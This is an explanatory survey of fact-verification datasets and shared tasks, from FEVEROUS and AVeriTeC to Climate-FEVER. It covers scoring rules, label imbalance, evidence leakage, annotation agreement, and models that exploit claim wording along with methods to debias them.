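The FEVEROUS score works like the FEVER score, with a limit of five sentences and 25 table cells of evidence. The main difference is that a system must also return the recorded evidence for NEI claims. A system therefore can't score 33.33% by labelling every claim NEI and returning no evidence, as it could in FEVER.

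The dataset's baseline system found complete evidence for 29% of test claims, and for 18% of test claims it both found complete evidence and gave the right label. The 18% figure fell to 12% when the system used only sentences and 5% when it used only tables. The verdict step did worst on NEI, which makes up only 5% of the claims. Even with the gold evidence, its F1 on that label was 0.34, compared with 0.89 for SUPPORTED and 0.87 for REFUTED.

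Paid writers still wrote the claims in FEVEROUS. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leaves out a common way of misleading people, which is to present true facts out of context. None of the three labels fits such a claim.

### The problem of missing counter-evidence

In 2022, Max Glockner and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the approach. They argued that misinformation often spreads when reliable information is scarce, so there may be no document that contradicts it. A system that follows FEVER's approach can refute a claim only if it finds such a document.

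FEVER avoids this difficulty because its writers made false claims by altering facts from Wikipedia, which therefore already contained the counter-evidence. For an invented story about a new virus, such evidence may not exist. Professional fact-checkers can still respond, for example by tracing the story to its source and showing that the source does not support it, but a FEVER system that finds no contradiction has to answer "not enough info" (NEI).

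Datasets of real claims can hide the problem by including evidence from after the event. If the evidence contains a fact-checker's article about the claim, a system need only copy the article's conclusion. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), Glockner's team held that realistic evidence must be sufficient for the verdict and must not leak the fact-check itself. The team found leaked evidence for most of the false claims in one dataset built from web searches.

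The objection applies most strongly to new rumours. Many false claims repeat old ones or misstate published figures, so evidence against them already exists. But a high FEVER score does not show how a system would handle a claim that nobody has written about yet.

### AVeriTeC moves to real claims

The organisers' next dataset, AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims), consists of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. It began with 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The team added 1,215 newer claims for the 2024 shared task, which is described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Systems receive each claim with details such as its speaker and date, and they can use evidence from anywhere on the web that was available before the claim was made.

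The gold evidence consists of questions and answers. One claim, attributed to the American politician Morgan Griffith in November 2020, is that the USA "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The first two answers give total emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and the third gives an estimated rise of 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", a fourth label that covers the kind of selective truth FEVEROUS left out.

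To check that the evidence was sufficient, the team had one annotator write the questions and answers and choose a verdict. Another annotator then chose a verdict after seeing only the claim and those answers. If they disagreed, a second pair repeated the process, and the team discarded the claim if that pair also disagreed.

These rules meet the two conditions on evidence but only partly resolve Glockner's objection. Annotators knew what to look for because they had the fact-checker's article, while a system starts without it. The filter is also more likely to keep claims with clear evidence, because two people are most likely to agree on those.

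### A score for evidence from the web

An exact match with gold sentences makes little sense when the same fact can appear on thousands of websites. The 2024 contest therefore compared a system's questions and answers with the gold ones using METEOR, a measure of how similar two texts are in wording. An algorithm paired the two sets in the way that gave the highest total similarity, using each item at most once:

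evidence score = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of gold pairs

A system received credit for a claim if its verdict was correct and its evidence score was at least 0.25. Only the system's first ten question-and-answer pairs counted.

Unlike the FEVER score, this rule does not require complete evidence. Suppose a system finds the two emissions totals for the Griffith claim, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, but misses the rise in 2018, the answer that makes the claim a case of cherry-picking. Its evidence score is still (0.5 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 = 0.30, which is enough to pass.

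Searching the web through a commercial service was expensive, so the organisers also supplied a collection of about 955 documents for each claim. It contained the annotators' sources and the results of many related searches. Some of those searches used the wrong names, dates or events, to add plausible but irrelevant documents. Most teams used this collection, but Papelo, which had also competed in 2018, used Google and came fifth.

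Twenty-one teams entered, and TUDA_MAI won with 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. Its system used GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, to write questions, answer them from the documents and decide the verdict. HUMANE came second with 57% using models that anyone could download.

The mix of labels makes the 63% score less impressive. About 64% of the test claims were refuted, so a system that always found adequate evidence and always answered "refuted" would have scored slightly higher than the winner, TUDA_MAI. TUDA_MAI scored 73% on refuted claims, but only 12% on claims with not enough evidence and 19% on those with conflicting evidence. The average across all entries was 6% on each of these two rare labels. Papelo had blocked its system from using either label because the language model predicted them too often.

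The evidence scores had more serious faults. Repeating each question two more times raised the baseline's result by half a point. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also had the teams rate samples of each other's evidence, and compared 278 ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.005 for coverage, meaning how much of the gold evidence a system had reproduced, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In one case, a system's evidence gave numbers that contradicted the gold evidence but scored well because the wording was similar.

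Human raters nevertheless put the teams in much the same order as the official ranking. Averages over many claims can separate strong systems from weak ones even when differences between individual answers are mostly noise, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the 63% figure.

The organisers also found that the documents for some claims included the fact-checkers' own articles, the same kind of leak that Glockner's team had warned about. They removed the articles and opened a new evaluation page, but the contest results come from the original collection, so they may be somewhat too high.

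### The 2025 rules

Most of the 2024 systems depended on commercial models. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for ruling these out in 2025. Companies change their models, which makes results impossible to reproduce. Teams with more money had an advantage. Fact-checking organisations often have small budgets, and some cannot send sensitive material to an outside company.

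The new rules allowed only open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A system had to fit on one graphics processor with 23 GB of memory and average no more than a minute per claim over the 1,000 test claims. It could search only the documents supplied. The organisers ran every system themselves to check that it followed the rules. The limits applied only to the test, so teams could still use larger or commercial models for training.

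The scoring changed too. In place of METEOR, the organisers used Ev2R, in which a language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports:

evidence recall = gold facts supported by the system's evidence / all gold facts

As before, a correct verdict counted only if the evidence score was above a threshold. Akhtar and colleagues illustrate the fault in the old method with two pieces of evidence about drinking in South Africa. One ranks the country ninth of 53 African countries, and the other puts consumption at 7.1 litres per person. Either might settle a claim about how much South Africans drink, but they share few words. Ev2R handles paraphrases better, but it too compares everything with the gold evidence. If the gold evidence is the rank, the figure in litres does not support it, so a system that used that figure would still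 lose credit.

Seven teams took part, and six beat the baseline, a smaller and faster version of HUMANE's 2024 system. CTU AIC, from the Czech Technical University, won with 33.17%. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes how the team adapted its system from the year before to the new limits. The simple system retrieves passages and gives them to a language model in one long prompt.

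The fall from 63% to 33% came with new claims, limited hardware and different scoring, so it doesn't show that systems had become half as good. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) later tested CTU AIC's system on AVeriTeC claims under the 2024 scoring rule, and it reached 53.6%. They used a different selection of claims, but the result suggests that the new scoring accounts for much of the drop. Systems still did poorly on the two rare labels regardless of the rules. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in 2025 scored above 10% on either of them.

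### Images in 2026

The ninth FEVER workshop, held in Rabat in March 2026, turned to claims that combine text with pictures. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of claims online involve both text and media. The task's dataset has 1,297 claims taken from fact-checkers' articles, 352 of them in the test set. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search for about two thirds of the test claims. This method finds web pages with the same or a similar picture, and can show, for example, that a photograph is older than the event it supposedly depicts.

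The score again required a correct verdict and an evidence score above a threshold, this time 0.3. If a piece of gold evidence included an image, the system's evidence had to include a sufficiently similar one. The organisers dropped the previous year's restriction on commercial models. Six teams entered the final test, and HUMANE won with 54.55%, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. ADA-AGGR followed with 53.69%, and the baseline scored 11.36%.

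Refuted claims made up 95.3% of the training set and 78.1% of the test set, so systems had few examples of the other labels to learn from. HUMANE scored zero on claims labelled "not enough evidence". The baseline did best on that label with 19%, but the test set had only about 21 such claims, so it got four right.

Cao and colleagues also considered whether the commercial models had seen the claims during training. In the test set, 22 claims date from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. HUMANE scored 72.73% on those and 53.33% on the older ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. With so few recent claims, the comparison can rule out only a large effect, and the newer claims may have been easier to research.

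Automatic evidence scores matched human ratings better than in 2024, but still weakly. On coverage, the correlation between scores and ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For evidence from HUMANE, the winning team, the correlation between scores and ratings was only 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, which raters often considered sufficient, but the automatic scorer checked for the images in the gold evidence.

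## Do systems read the evidence or guess from the claim's wording?

A model can do fairly well on FEVER without seeing any evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT to label claims from their text alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% by chance. The verdict model from UNC-NLP, the 2018 winner, scored 69.7% on the same claims with evidence.

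The eight-point gap understates how much evidence helps, because UNC-NLP's system had to find its own evidence and often missed some. The gap is much larger when a stronger model receives the gold evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports a macro-F1 of 88.69% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in that setting.

*Fool Me Twice* gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same kind of model with and without evidence. It leaves out the NEI claims, which have no gold evidence. On the remaining two labels, where random guessing would get 50%, BERT scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 93.3% with the evidence.

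### Clues left by the writers

Many of the clues come from negated claims, which writers made with "not" or phrases such as "failed to" and "is incapable of". These claims were usually labeled REFUTED.

Schuster and colleagues searched the training claims for pairs of words that tend to occur with one label. A simple ranking by percentage would favour rare pairs that happened to appear once or twice with the same label. They therefore used local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

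LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log(p(label | phrase) / p(label))

The first factor measures how often the phrase and the label occur together. The logarithm is zero if the phrase makes the label no more likely than usual. These are some of the highest-ranked pairs:

| Phrase | Associated label | Share with that label, training | Share with that label, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | REFUTED | 83% | 90% |
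| yet to | REFUTED | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | REFUTED | 87% | 97% |
| least one | SUPPORTED | 90% | 77% |
| person who | SUPPORTED | 90% | 61% |
| american actor | SUPPORTED | 79% | 45% |
| award winning | NEI | 52% | 79% |
| finished college | NEI | 68% | 42% |

About 20% of training claims are REFUTED, but a claim containing "did not" is four times as likely to have that label. Wording that predicts REFUTED is at least as reliable in the development set as in the training set. Wording that predicts SUPPORTED is less reliable there, partly because that label is less common than in the training set. Phrases like "at least one" and "a person who" probably come from the mutation that makes a claim more general, which keeps a true claim true.

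Schuster and colleagues estimate that certain phrases in the claims could reveal the label for 34.3% of the REFUTED claims in the development set, 32.8% of the SUPPORTED claims and 16.2% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI) claims.

A claim-only model might also succeed because it has learned facts about the world. Anyone who has heard of Tipper Gore can reject the FEVER claim that she "was created in 1048". To measure this effect, the team trained two versions of an older, smaller model. The version that started with word representations learned from general text scored 57.3%, while the one that started with random representations, and so had no prior knowledge, scored 54.1%. Wording alone therefore accounts for most of the advantage over guessing. BERT scored four points higher than the better version, either because it had learned facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, or because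 it handles phrasing better.

### Can ignore, or does ignore?

None of this proves that a model given the evidence ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. Without the relevant context, the person has to cheat, but with all the information they may still learn to do the task properly.

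They tested this on two natural language inference datasets with similar clues. They chose examples that a simple model could solve from shortcuts, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the statement is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original context places her in a lush green field, which contradicts the statement. In the edited context, she rides the ox through the Sahara, which supports it.

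A RoBERTa model trained on the unedited data labelled 75% to 90% of the edited examples correctly for seven of the eight kinds of label change. For the eighth, where the edit turned an undecided statement into a supported one, it labelled only 42% correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score without context is a warning sign that still needs checking. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

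*Fool Me Twice* tested this directly on FEVER by dividing the development claims into easy ones, which the claim-only model had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. A model that ignored the evidence and relied on the same clues would score close to zero on the hard claims. BERT with gold evidence scored 79.3% on them, so it must have used the evidence in most cases. But it still got 20.7% of the hard claims wrong, compared with 2.9% of the easy ones. Misleading wording may explain much of that difference, although some hard claims are probably difficult for other reasons too.

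### The symmetric test set

A stricter test uses the same claim with different evidence. Schuster and colleagues built one by taking a FEVER claim with its evidence and writing a second claim and a second evidence sentence that state the opposite. One original claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", refuted by a sentence saying that he played point guard for the team for 13 seasons. Combining the old and new sentences gives four pairs:

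| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |

A model that reads only the claim has to give the same answer both times it sees that claim. It is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50%, however many clues it has learned. The same applies to a model that reads only the evidence.

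The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals that UNC-NLP's model had labelled correctly. Two people who checked a sample of 285 pairs agreed with 94% of the labels, so the pairs don't confuse human readers.

BERT's score fell from 86.2% on FEVER's SUPPORTED and REFUTED development claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, and the score of UNC-NLP's model fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained BERT themselves in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* and found a similar drop, from 85.99% to 56.49%.

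These scores are further from blind guessing than they look, because Schuster and colleagues left the original pairs out of their figures. A model that relied only on the claim's wording and got an original pair right would get only one of the other three right, or 33%.

The test also can't show whether a model failed because it relied on the phrase "did not" or because it relied on facts it already knew. Magic Johnson did play for the Lakers, so a model that has learned this fact may reject the invented sentence about the Giants even if it has learned nothing about "did not". In either case the model has failed at the FEVER task, which is to judge the claim by the evidence given.

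### Training against the clues

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the clues by reweighting the training data, giving some claims more influence until each phrase was about equally common with every label. Suppose 100 training claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are REFUTED. If those 83 keep a weight of 1 and the other 17 get a weight of about 9, the REFUTED share of the total weight falls to 35%, the figure the team reached for this phrase. Because a claim usually contains several phrases, an optimisation procedure chooses the weights by considering all phrases together, and it penalises very large weights.

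Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a method called product of experts. They trained a claim-only model alongside the full model and multiplied the two models' probabilities for each label:

combined probability of a label ∝ claim-only probability × full-model probability

Training adjusts the full model to reduce the errors of this combination. Suppose a claim contains "did not" and the claim-only model gives REFUTED a probability of 90%. If the claim is REFUTED, the combined answer is already good and the full model learns little from it. If the claim is SUPPORTED, the full model has to give SUPPORTED a probability of 90% to bring the combination to 50%. The full model therefore learns most from claims with misleading wording, for which it needs the evidence. After training, the claim-only model is discarded.

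This version of the method requires someone to know in advance that the clues are in the claim. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a very small language model that saw the whole input, expecting a weak model to pick up the easy clues by itself. They examined 1,000 of the small model's most confident errors on an inference dataset. In 46% of them, the model had predicted a contradiction, and nearly all of those statements contained a negation.

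Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) reran reweighting and product of experts in *Mind the Trade-off*, averaging five runs of each. They also tested their own method, which trains a model to be less confident about examples that a claim-only model can easily classify.

| Study | Training of BERT | FEVER development set | Symmetric set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Ordinary | 86.2% | 58.3% |
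| Schuster and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.99% | 56.49% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 86.46% | 66.25% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% |
| Utama and colleagues | Reweighting | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Utama and colleagues | Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Utama and colleagues | Reduced confidence | 86.4% | 60.5% |

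In the original studies, reweighting recovered about an eighth of the lost accuracy and product of experts about a third. In the rerun the two methods tied, but product of experts lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by 2.5 points. The rerun used a simpler claim-only model, which may explain part of the difference. Results on the small test set also varied by about 1.5 points between runs. Both methods give real but modest gains, and there is little basis for preferring either.

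A more direct remedy is to train on symmetric pairs. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) further trained BERT on about half of an enlarged set of 1,420 pairs. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. The new pairs had no NEI examples, so the model partly lost its ability to predict that label. Thorne and Vlachos then added a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for FEVER, which kept accuracy on FEVER at 82.2% and still gave 85.1% on the symmetric pairs.

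### FEVER 2.0

The organisers of the second shared task, in 2019, invited people to attack the systems. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe three phases in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. "Builders" submitted systems trained on FEVER. "Breakers" then wrote up to 1,000 new claims each, divided equally among the three labels, to make those systems fail. They could test samples of 50 claims twice a day on eight systems, including the baseline and the top four from 2018. Finally, "fixers" received half of the breakers' claims to help improve a system, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

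Breakers could have won easily with ungrammatical or wrongly labelled claims, so the organisers checked every claim. A breaker's score, called potency, was

potency = share of correct claims × average over systems of (1 − FEVER score)

The winner, TMLab, generated most of its claims with a version of the language model GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia text. The organisers accepted 84.81% of its claims, and its potency was 66.83%. Together, these figures imply that the eight systems averaged a FEVER score of about 21% on them.

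A system's resilience was its average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, weighted toward breakers whose claims were more often correct. UNC-NLP fell from 64.21% on the ordinary test set to 30.47%. The best new system, DOMLIN, fell from 68.46% to 35.82%. Papelo, which placed fourth in 2018, was the most resilient, with 37.31%. Five of the eight systems scored below the roughly 33% that a program would get by always answering NEI.

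The results for single types of attack show where the systems failed:

| Attack | Average FEVER score | Average label accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from several pages | 31.54% | 51.64% | 130 |
| Rewritten dates, such as "4 years before 2005" for "in 2001" | 27.53% | 34.18% | 94 |
| Replaced words | 28.87% | 29.08% | 71 |
| Comparisons of the size of places | 0% | 16.12% | 38 |
| Paraphrases using words from unrelated texts | 0% | 43.06% | 9 |

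Systems chose the right label for about half of the claims that needed several pages, but they also returned complete evidence for only about a third of the claims. They labelled some of the paraphrases correctly, although no system found complete evidence for any of them. However, there were only nine paraphrases and three possible labels, so many of the correct answers could be due to luck.

Only one team, CUNLP, entered the last phase. It had also been a breaker, and *DeSePtion* (2020), its account of the work, says that it submitted 1,000 claims, far more than the other two qualifying teams. CUNLP improved its system's search for evidence on several pages and added rules for arithmetic with dates. The system's resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%, and its ordinary FEVER score rose by 1.72 points. The team had designed these repairs around its own attacks, which were part of the test,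 so the gain in resilience may overstate how well they would work against new attacks.

FEVER 2.0 tested complete systems, so a low score could come from either the search or the verdict. VitaminC later tested the verdict step alone by giving ALBERT, a model trained on FEVER, the breakers' SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims along with the gold evidence. The larger version of ALBERT scored 72.6%, compared with 96.5% on FEVER's own claims, so the verdict step accounted for much of the weakness.

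### VitaminC

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, scaled up the symmetric set's approach by using real edits to Wikipedia. An edit that changes a fact provides two nearly identical sentences that state different facts. Some edits record new events that change whether a claim is true. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until the tennis player won in July 2019, so a model that labels every claim containing "failed to" as REFUTED would have been wrong before that date and right afterwards.

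The team collected about 200 million revisions, mostly from popular pages and pages used in FEVER. A classifier selected about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each confirmed edit, writers produced two claims where possible, one supported by the old sentence and refuted by the new one, and another supported by the new sentence and refuted by the old one. In one example, the old sentence says that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and the new one calls this a superstition. The edit changes the label of the claim "Spayed animals gain weight" from SUPPORTED to REFUTED.

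Real edits produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs came from FEVER claims for which annotators invented contrary evidence, as in the symmetric set.

The most direct measurement is how often a model changes its verdict when the evidence for a FEVER claim changes. The rate would be 0% for a model that ignored the evidence and 100% for a perfect one. The smaller ALBERT model, trained on FEVER, changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Training it on VitaminC as well raised this to 86% and reduced its accuracy on FEVER only from 95.1% to 94.2%. For the larger ALBERT model, the same additional training raised the rate of changed verdicts from 65% to 91%.

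| Test | Larger ALBERT, trained on FEVER | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| VitaminC, real edits | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| Symmetric set | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| FEVER 2.0 claims with gold evidence | 72.6% | 80.9% |

The gain on the symmetric set is unsurprising because a third of VitaminC was made in the same way. The eight-point gain on the FEVER 2.0 claims is better evidence of a general improvement, because other people wrote those claims using different methods. However, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) finds that about 47% of VitaminC's real edits change a number, so a model trained on it gets far more practice with numbers than with other kinds of fact.

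ALBERT scored 87.1% on the symmetric set after training on FEVER alone, with no correction for clues in the claims' wording. Its smaller version scored 81.2%, while BERT had scored less than 60% in the first studies in 2019. The studies may have used different versions of the test set and different training methods, but training on FEVER clearly does not have to lead to scores that low. Better models rely less on the wording, even when the training data still contain the clues.

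### A weaker signal in SciFact

Wadden and colleagues knew of these problems when they built SciFact, and the expert who wrote its negated claims avoided obvious words like "not". The team then trained a RoBERTa model on the claims alone, and it scored 44.5% on the development set. Always answering SUPPORTED, the most common label, would score about 41% (124 of 300 claims). In a set of this size, a difference of three points could be due to chance. With the gold evidence, the same kind of model scored 75.7%.

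The careful wording probably helped, and the small size of the dataset may have helped too. SciFact has only 809 training claims, so a model has far fewer examples than in FEVER to learn any remaining clues from.

The evidence alone may reveal more about the correct label than the claim alone does. A model that saw only the abstract chose the right label in 53.3% of cases. That is about 12 points better than always choosing the most common label, though Wadden and colleagues describe it as poor performance. One possible reason is that abstracts reporting a clear result are more likely to support or refute whatever claim they are paired with, which a claim-only test cannot detect.

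## How does Climate-FEVER differ from FEVER?

Climate-FEVER's claims come from the internet, while annotators wrote FEVER's claims for the dataset. FEVER's annotators also searched Wikipedia for evidence themselves, whereas Climate-FEVER's annotators judged only five sentences that a program had chosen for each claim. Labels such as SUPPORTED and NEI therefore mean different things in the two datasets. Climate-FEVER also has a fourth label, DISPUTED.

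### Collecting the claims

Diggelmann and colleagues used Google to find websites that make claims about climate change and copied the claims, partly by hand and partly with a program. They collected more than 3,000 claims, half from scientifically informed sources and half from sources that doubt or deny climate change.

FEVER has few claims about the climate. One of them, "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming", states a single fact about a single subject. A Climate-FEVER claim taken from the web combines an accusation that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, is "misleading humanity about climate change and sea levels" with a prediction that the sun will soon bring a new period of cooling. Evidence about solar activity could count against the prediction without bearing on the accusation.

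Climate scientists then decided which claims were "verifiable", with up to five of them voting on each. A verifiable claim had to meet two conditions:

- It is well-formed, meaning a single English sentence that is consistent, unambiguous and understandable without much background knowledge.
- It is "subjectively investigable", meaning that a collection such as Wikipedia could provide evidence that makes an investigator less uncertain about whether the claim is true.

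About half of the claims, 1,535, passed. They cover more than 20 topics, including Arctic ice, sea level and coral reefs.

Climate-FEVER contains real claims, but only those that make sense as one sentence out of context. One claim was rejected as inconsistent because it blamed "unprecedented climate change" for a sea-level rise of 0.0 cm at Sydney Harbour. Another was rejected because it gave the emissions of "all commercial operations" without making clear that this meant commercial flights. A third, about ocean acidity, was rejected because it was two sentences long, although its content was no harder to check than that of many accepted claims.

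The second condition is much weaker than FEVER's standard for evidence. Information can reduce uncertainty about a claim without settling it, and many verifiable claims may therefore have only partial evidence.

### Five sentences per claim

Diggelmann and colleagues searched whole Wikipedia articles, not only the introductions, because they expected real claims to need more detailed evidence. Their program worked in three steps:

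1. It picked out the names and terms in the claim and retrieved ten articles with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.
2. A model trained on FEVER converted the claim and the articles' sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program kept the 100 sentences closest to the claim.
3. A second model trained on FEVER scored those sentences for relevance, and the program kept the best five.

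The second model had learned to distinguish FEVER's gold evidence from random Wikipedia sentences. Like the verdict model that Thorne and colleagues trained with random sentences, it was trained on few sentences that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim.

Annotators labelled each of the resulting 7,675 pairs of claim and sentence SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NEI. They did not look for better evidence if the five sentences were poor, whereas FEVER annotators could search other pages before choosing NEI. An NEI label in Climate-FEVER therefore means only that these five sentences do not provide enough evidence to judge the claim, even if the next paragraph of the same article does.

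### From sentence labels to a claim label

The label of each sentence is the one that most annotators chose, or NEI if there was a tie. The five sentence labels then determine the label of the claim:

- SUPPORTED if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it
- REFUTED if at least one sentence refutes it and none supports it
- DISPUTED if at least one sentence supports it and at least one refutes it
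- NEI if all five sentences are NEI

These are some of the paper's examples, with the claims shortened:

| Claim | Supporting | Refuting | NEI | Claim label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper by McKitrick and Michaels attributes half of the warming from 1980 to 2002 to urban heat. | 1 | 0 | 4 | SUPPORTED |
| An article in *Science* showed that carbon dioxide lagged behind temperature by 200 to 1,000 years. | 1 | 1 | 3 | DISPUTED |
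| Droughts and floods have not changed since people began using fossil fuels. | 1 | 3 | 1 | DISPUTED |
| Polar ice receded modestly for several years from 2005. | 0 | 1 | 4 | REFUTED |

Ross McKitrick is an economist and Patrick Michaels was a professor of environmental studies. Four of the five sentences retrieved for the first claim describe their careers, their publications or a prediction by Michaels about future warming, and annotators labelled all four NEI. The fifth comes from Wikipedia's article on the urban heat island effect, the tendency of cities to be warmer than their surroundings. According to that sentence, the two men concluded from a statistical study that this effect could account for about half of the observed warming.

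That one sentence makes the claim SUPPORTED, and the label is correct because the claim is about what a paper concluded. But the label doesn't show whether the paper was right. Someone who used Climate-FEVER as a list of true and false statements about the climate could easily take the label as confirmation that cities caused half of global warming.

For the carbon dioxide claim, the supporting sentence describes Antarctic ice cores, which show that at the end of past ice ages carbon dioxide rose at the same time as the temperature or less than 1,000 years later. The refuting sentence says that carbon dioxide has followed recent warming by only five months. The claim is labeled DISPUTED because it has one supporting and one refuting sentence, but the two don't contradict each other, since one is about the distant past and the other about the present. Neither sentence mentions the article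 in *Science*, so they don't show whether the claim describes it correctly.

The polar ice claim is labelled REFUTED because of a single entry in a list of references, the title "Continued Sea Ice Decline in 2005", which only one annotator voted on. The word "continued" may conflict with the statement that the ice began to recede in 2005, but it is weak evidence for a verdict.

Because one sentence is enough, small error rates for sentences become larger ones for claims. Suppose that none of a claim's five sentences is real evidence, and annotators wrongly mark each as supporting 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the claim ends up SUPPORTED is

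1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The share of each label also depends partly on the decision to retrieve only five sentences per claim. Retrieving ten could turn an NEI claim into a SUPPORTED one, or a SUPPORTED one into a DISPUTED one, but never the reverse.

### The mix of labels

| Claim label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 655 | 42.7% |
| NEI | 474 | 30.9% |
| REFUTED | 253 | 16.5% |
| DISPUTED | 153 | 10.0% |

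Only about one claim in six is REFUTED, although half of the original collection came from sources that doubt or deny climate change. These sources also make accurate statements, such as when they correctly report what a sceptical paper concluded. Some false claims may also be labelled NEI because the program found nothing that contradicted them.

A claim can also be labelled SUPPORTED when the evidence covers only part of it. One claim is that the Greenland ice sheet already contributes heavily to sea-level rise, and that losing all of it would raise the oceans by six metres and flood many large cities. All five evidence sentences give a rise of about seven metres. None mentions flooded cities or the ice sheet's current contribution, but annotators marked all five as supporting the claim.

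This makes sense if the question is whether the claim is roughly right, because the true figure strengthens the claim's warning. It is a looser standard than FEVER's rule of caution.

### The case for disputed claims

FEVER has no label for a claim with evidence on both sides. Climate-FEVER includes such claims because, according to Diggelmann and colleagues, they "appear to be a common feature of real-world claims". The researchers consider the lack of contradictory evidence a drawback of FEVER and think future systems should learn to recognise such evidence.

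The claim about droughts and floods supports the case for a DISPUTED label. One retrieved sentence cites research that found little change in drought over the past 60 years, while others link climate change to more frequent or more intense droughts. A system that had to choose between SUPPORTED and REFUTED would hide this conflict in the evidence. The carbon dioxide claim is a weaker example, because its label results from vague wording. DISPUTED covers both situations, so a user who saw only the label could not tell whether researchers disagreed or the claim was vague.

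Diggelmann and colleagues tested a system trained on FEVER, which cannot predict DISPUTED, so they left out the 153 disputed claims. The system labelled 38.78% of the remaining 1,382 correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek, 2025), which re-examined 29 datasets of text about climate change, reports that several later studies also dropped the disputed claims and scored above 80%. Dropping them makes the task easier and removes what sets the dataset apart, so those scores are not comparable with results on all four labels.

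### How far did annotators agree?

The sentence labels had a low average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.334, which Diggelmann and colleagues take as a sign that the task is hard even for people. Calamai and colleagues and Usmanova and colleagues, writing in 2026, both call this figure Cohen's kappa, but Diggelmann and colleagues report it as Krippendorff's alpha.

Different annotators worked on ten batches of about 770 pairs each, and alpha ranged from 0.091 in one batch to 0.522 in another. The plain mean of the ten values is 0.284, so the published average must have been calculated in some other way, which the paper does not explain.

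Diggelmann and colleagues observed that training can improve agreement: two people annotating for the second time reached an alpha of 0.431. They also say that pairs of experts, such as climate scientists, tended to agree more, and cite two batches as examples. But those batches have alphas of 0.283 and 0.106, both below the published average, so they do not support the statement about experts. The batch numbers may be a misprint.

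The paper's account of the votes is inconsistent too. According to the method section, the team collected five votes for each pair, but in the results the average is 2.4 and the minimum is two. Some of the printed examples, including the one about polar ice, have only one vote.

Having so few votes per sentence directly affects the labels. When a sentence has two votes and they differ, the rule labels it NEI because the vote is tied. Six of the ten batches averaged exactly two votes per sentence, and annotators disagreed on about 44% of the sentences in them. If each of those sentences had two votes, about 2,000 sentences, or a quarter of the dataset, are NEI because of a disagreement. In many of these cases, one of the two annotators must have thought that the sentence supported or refuted the claim.

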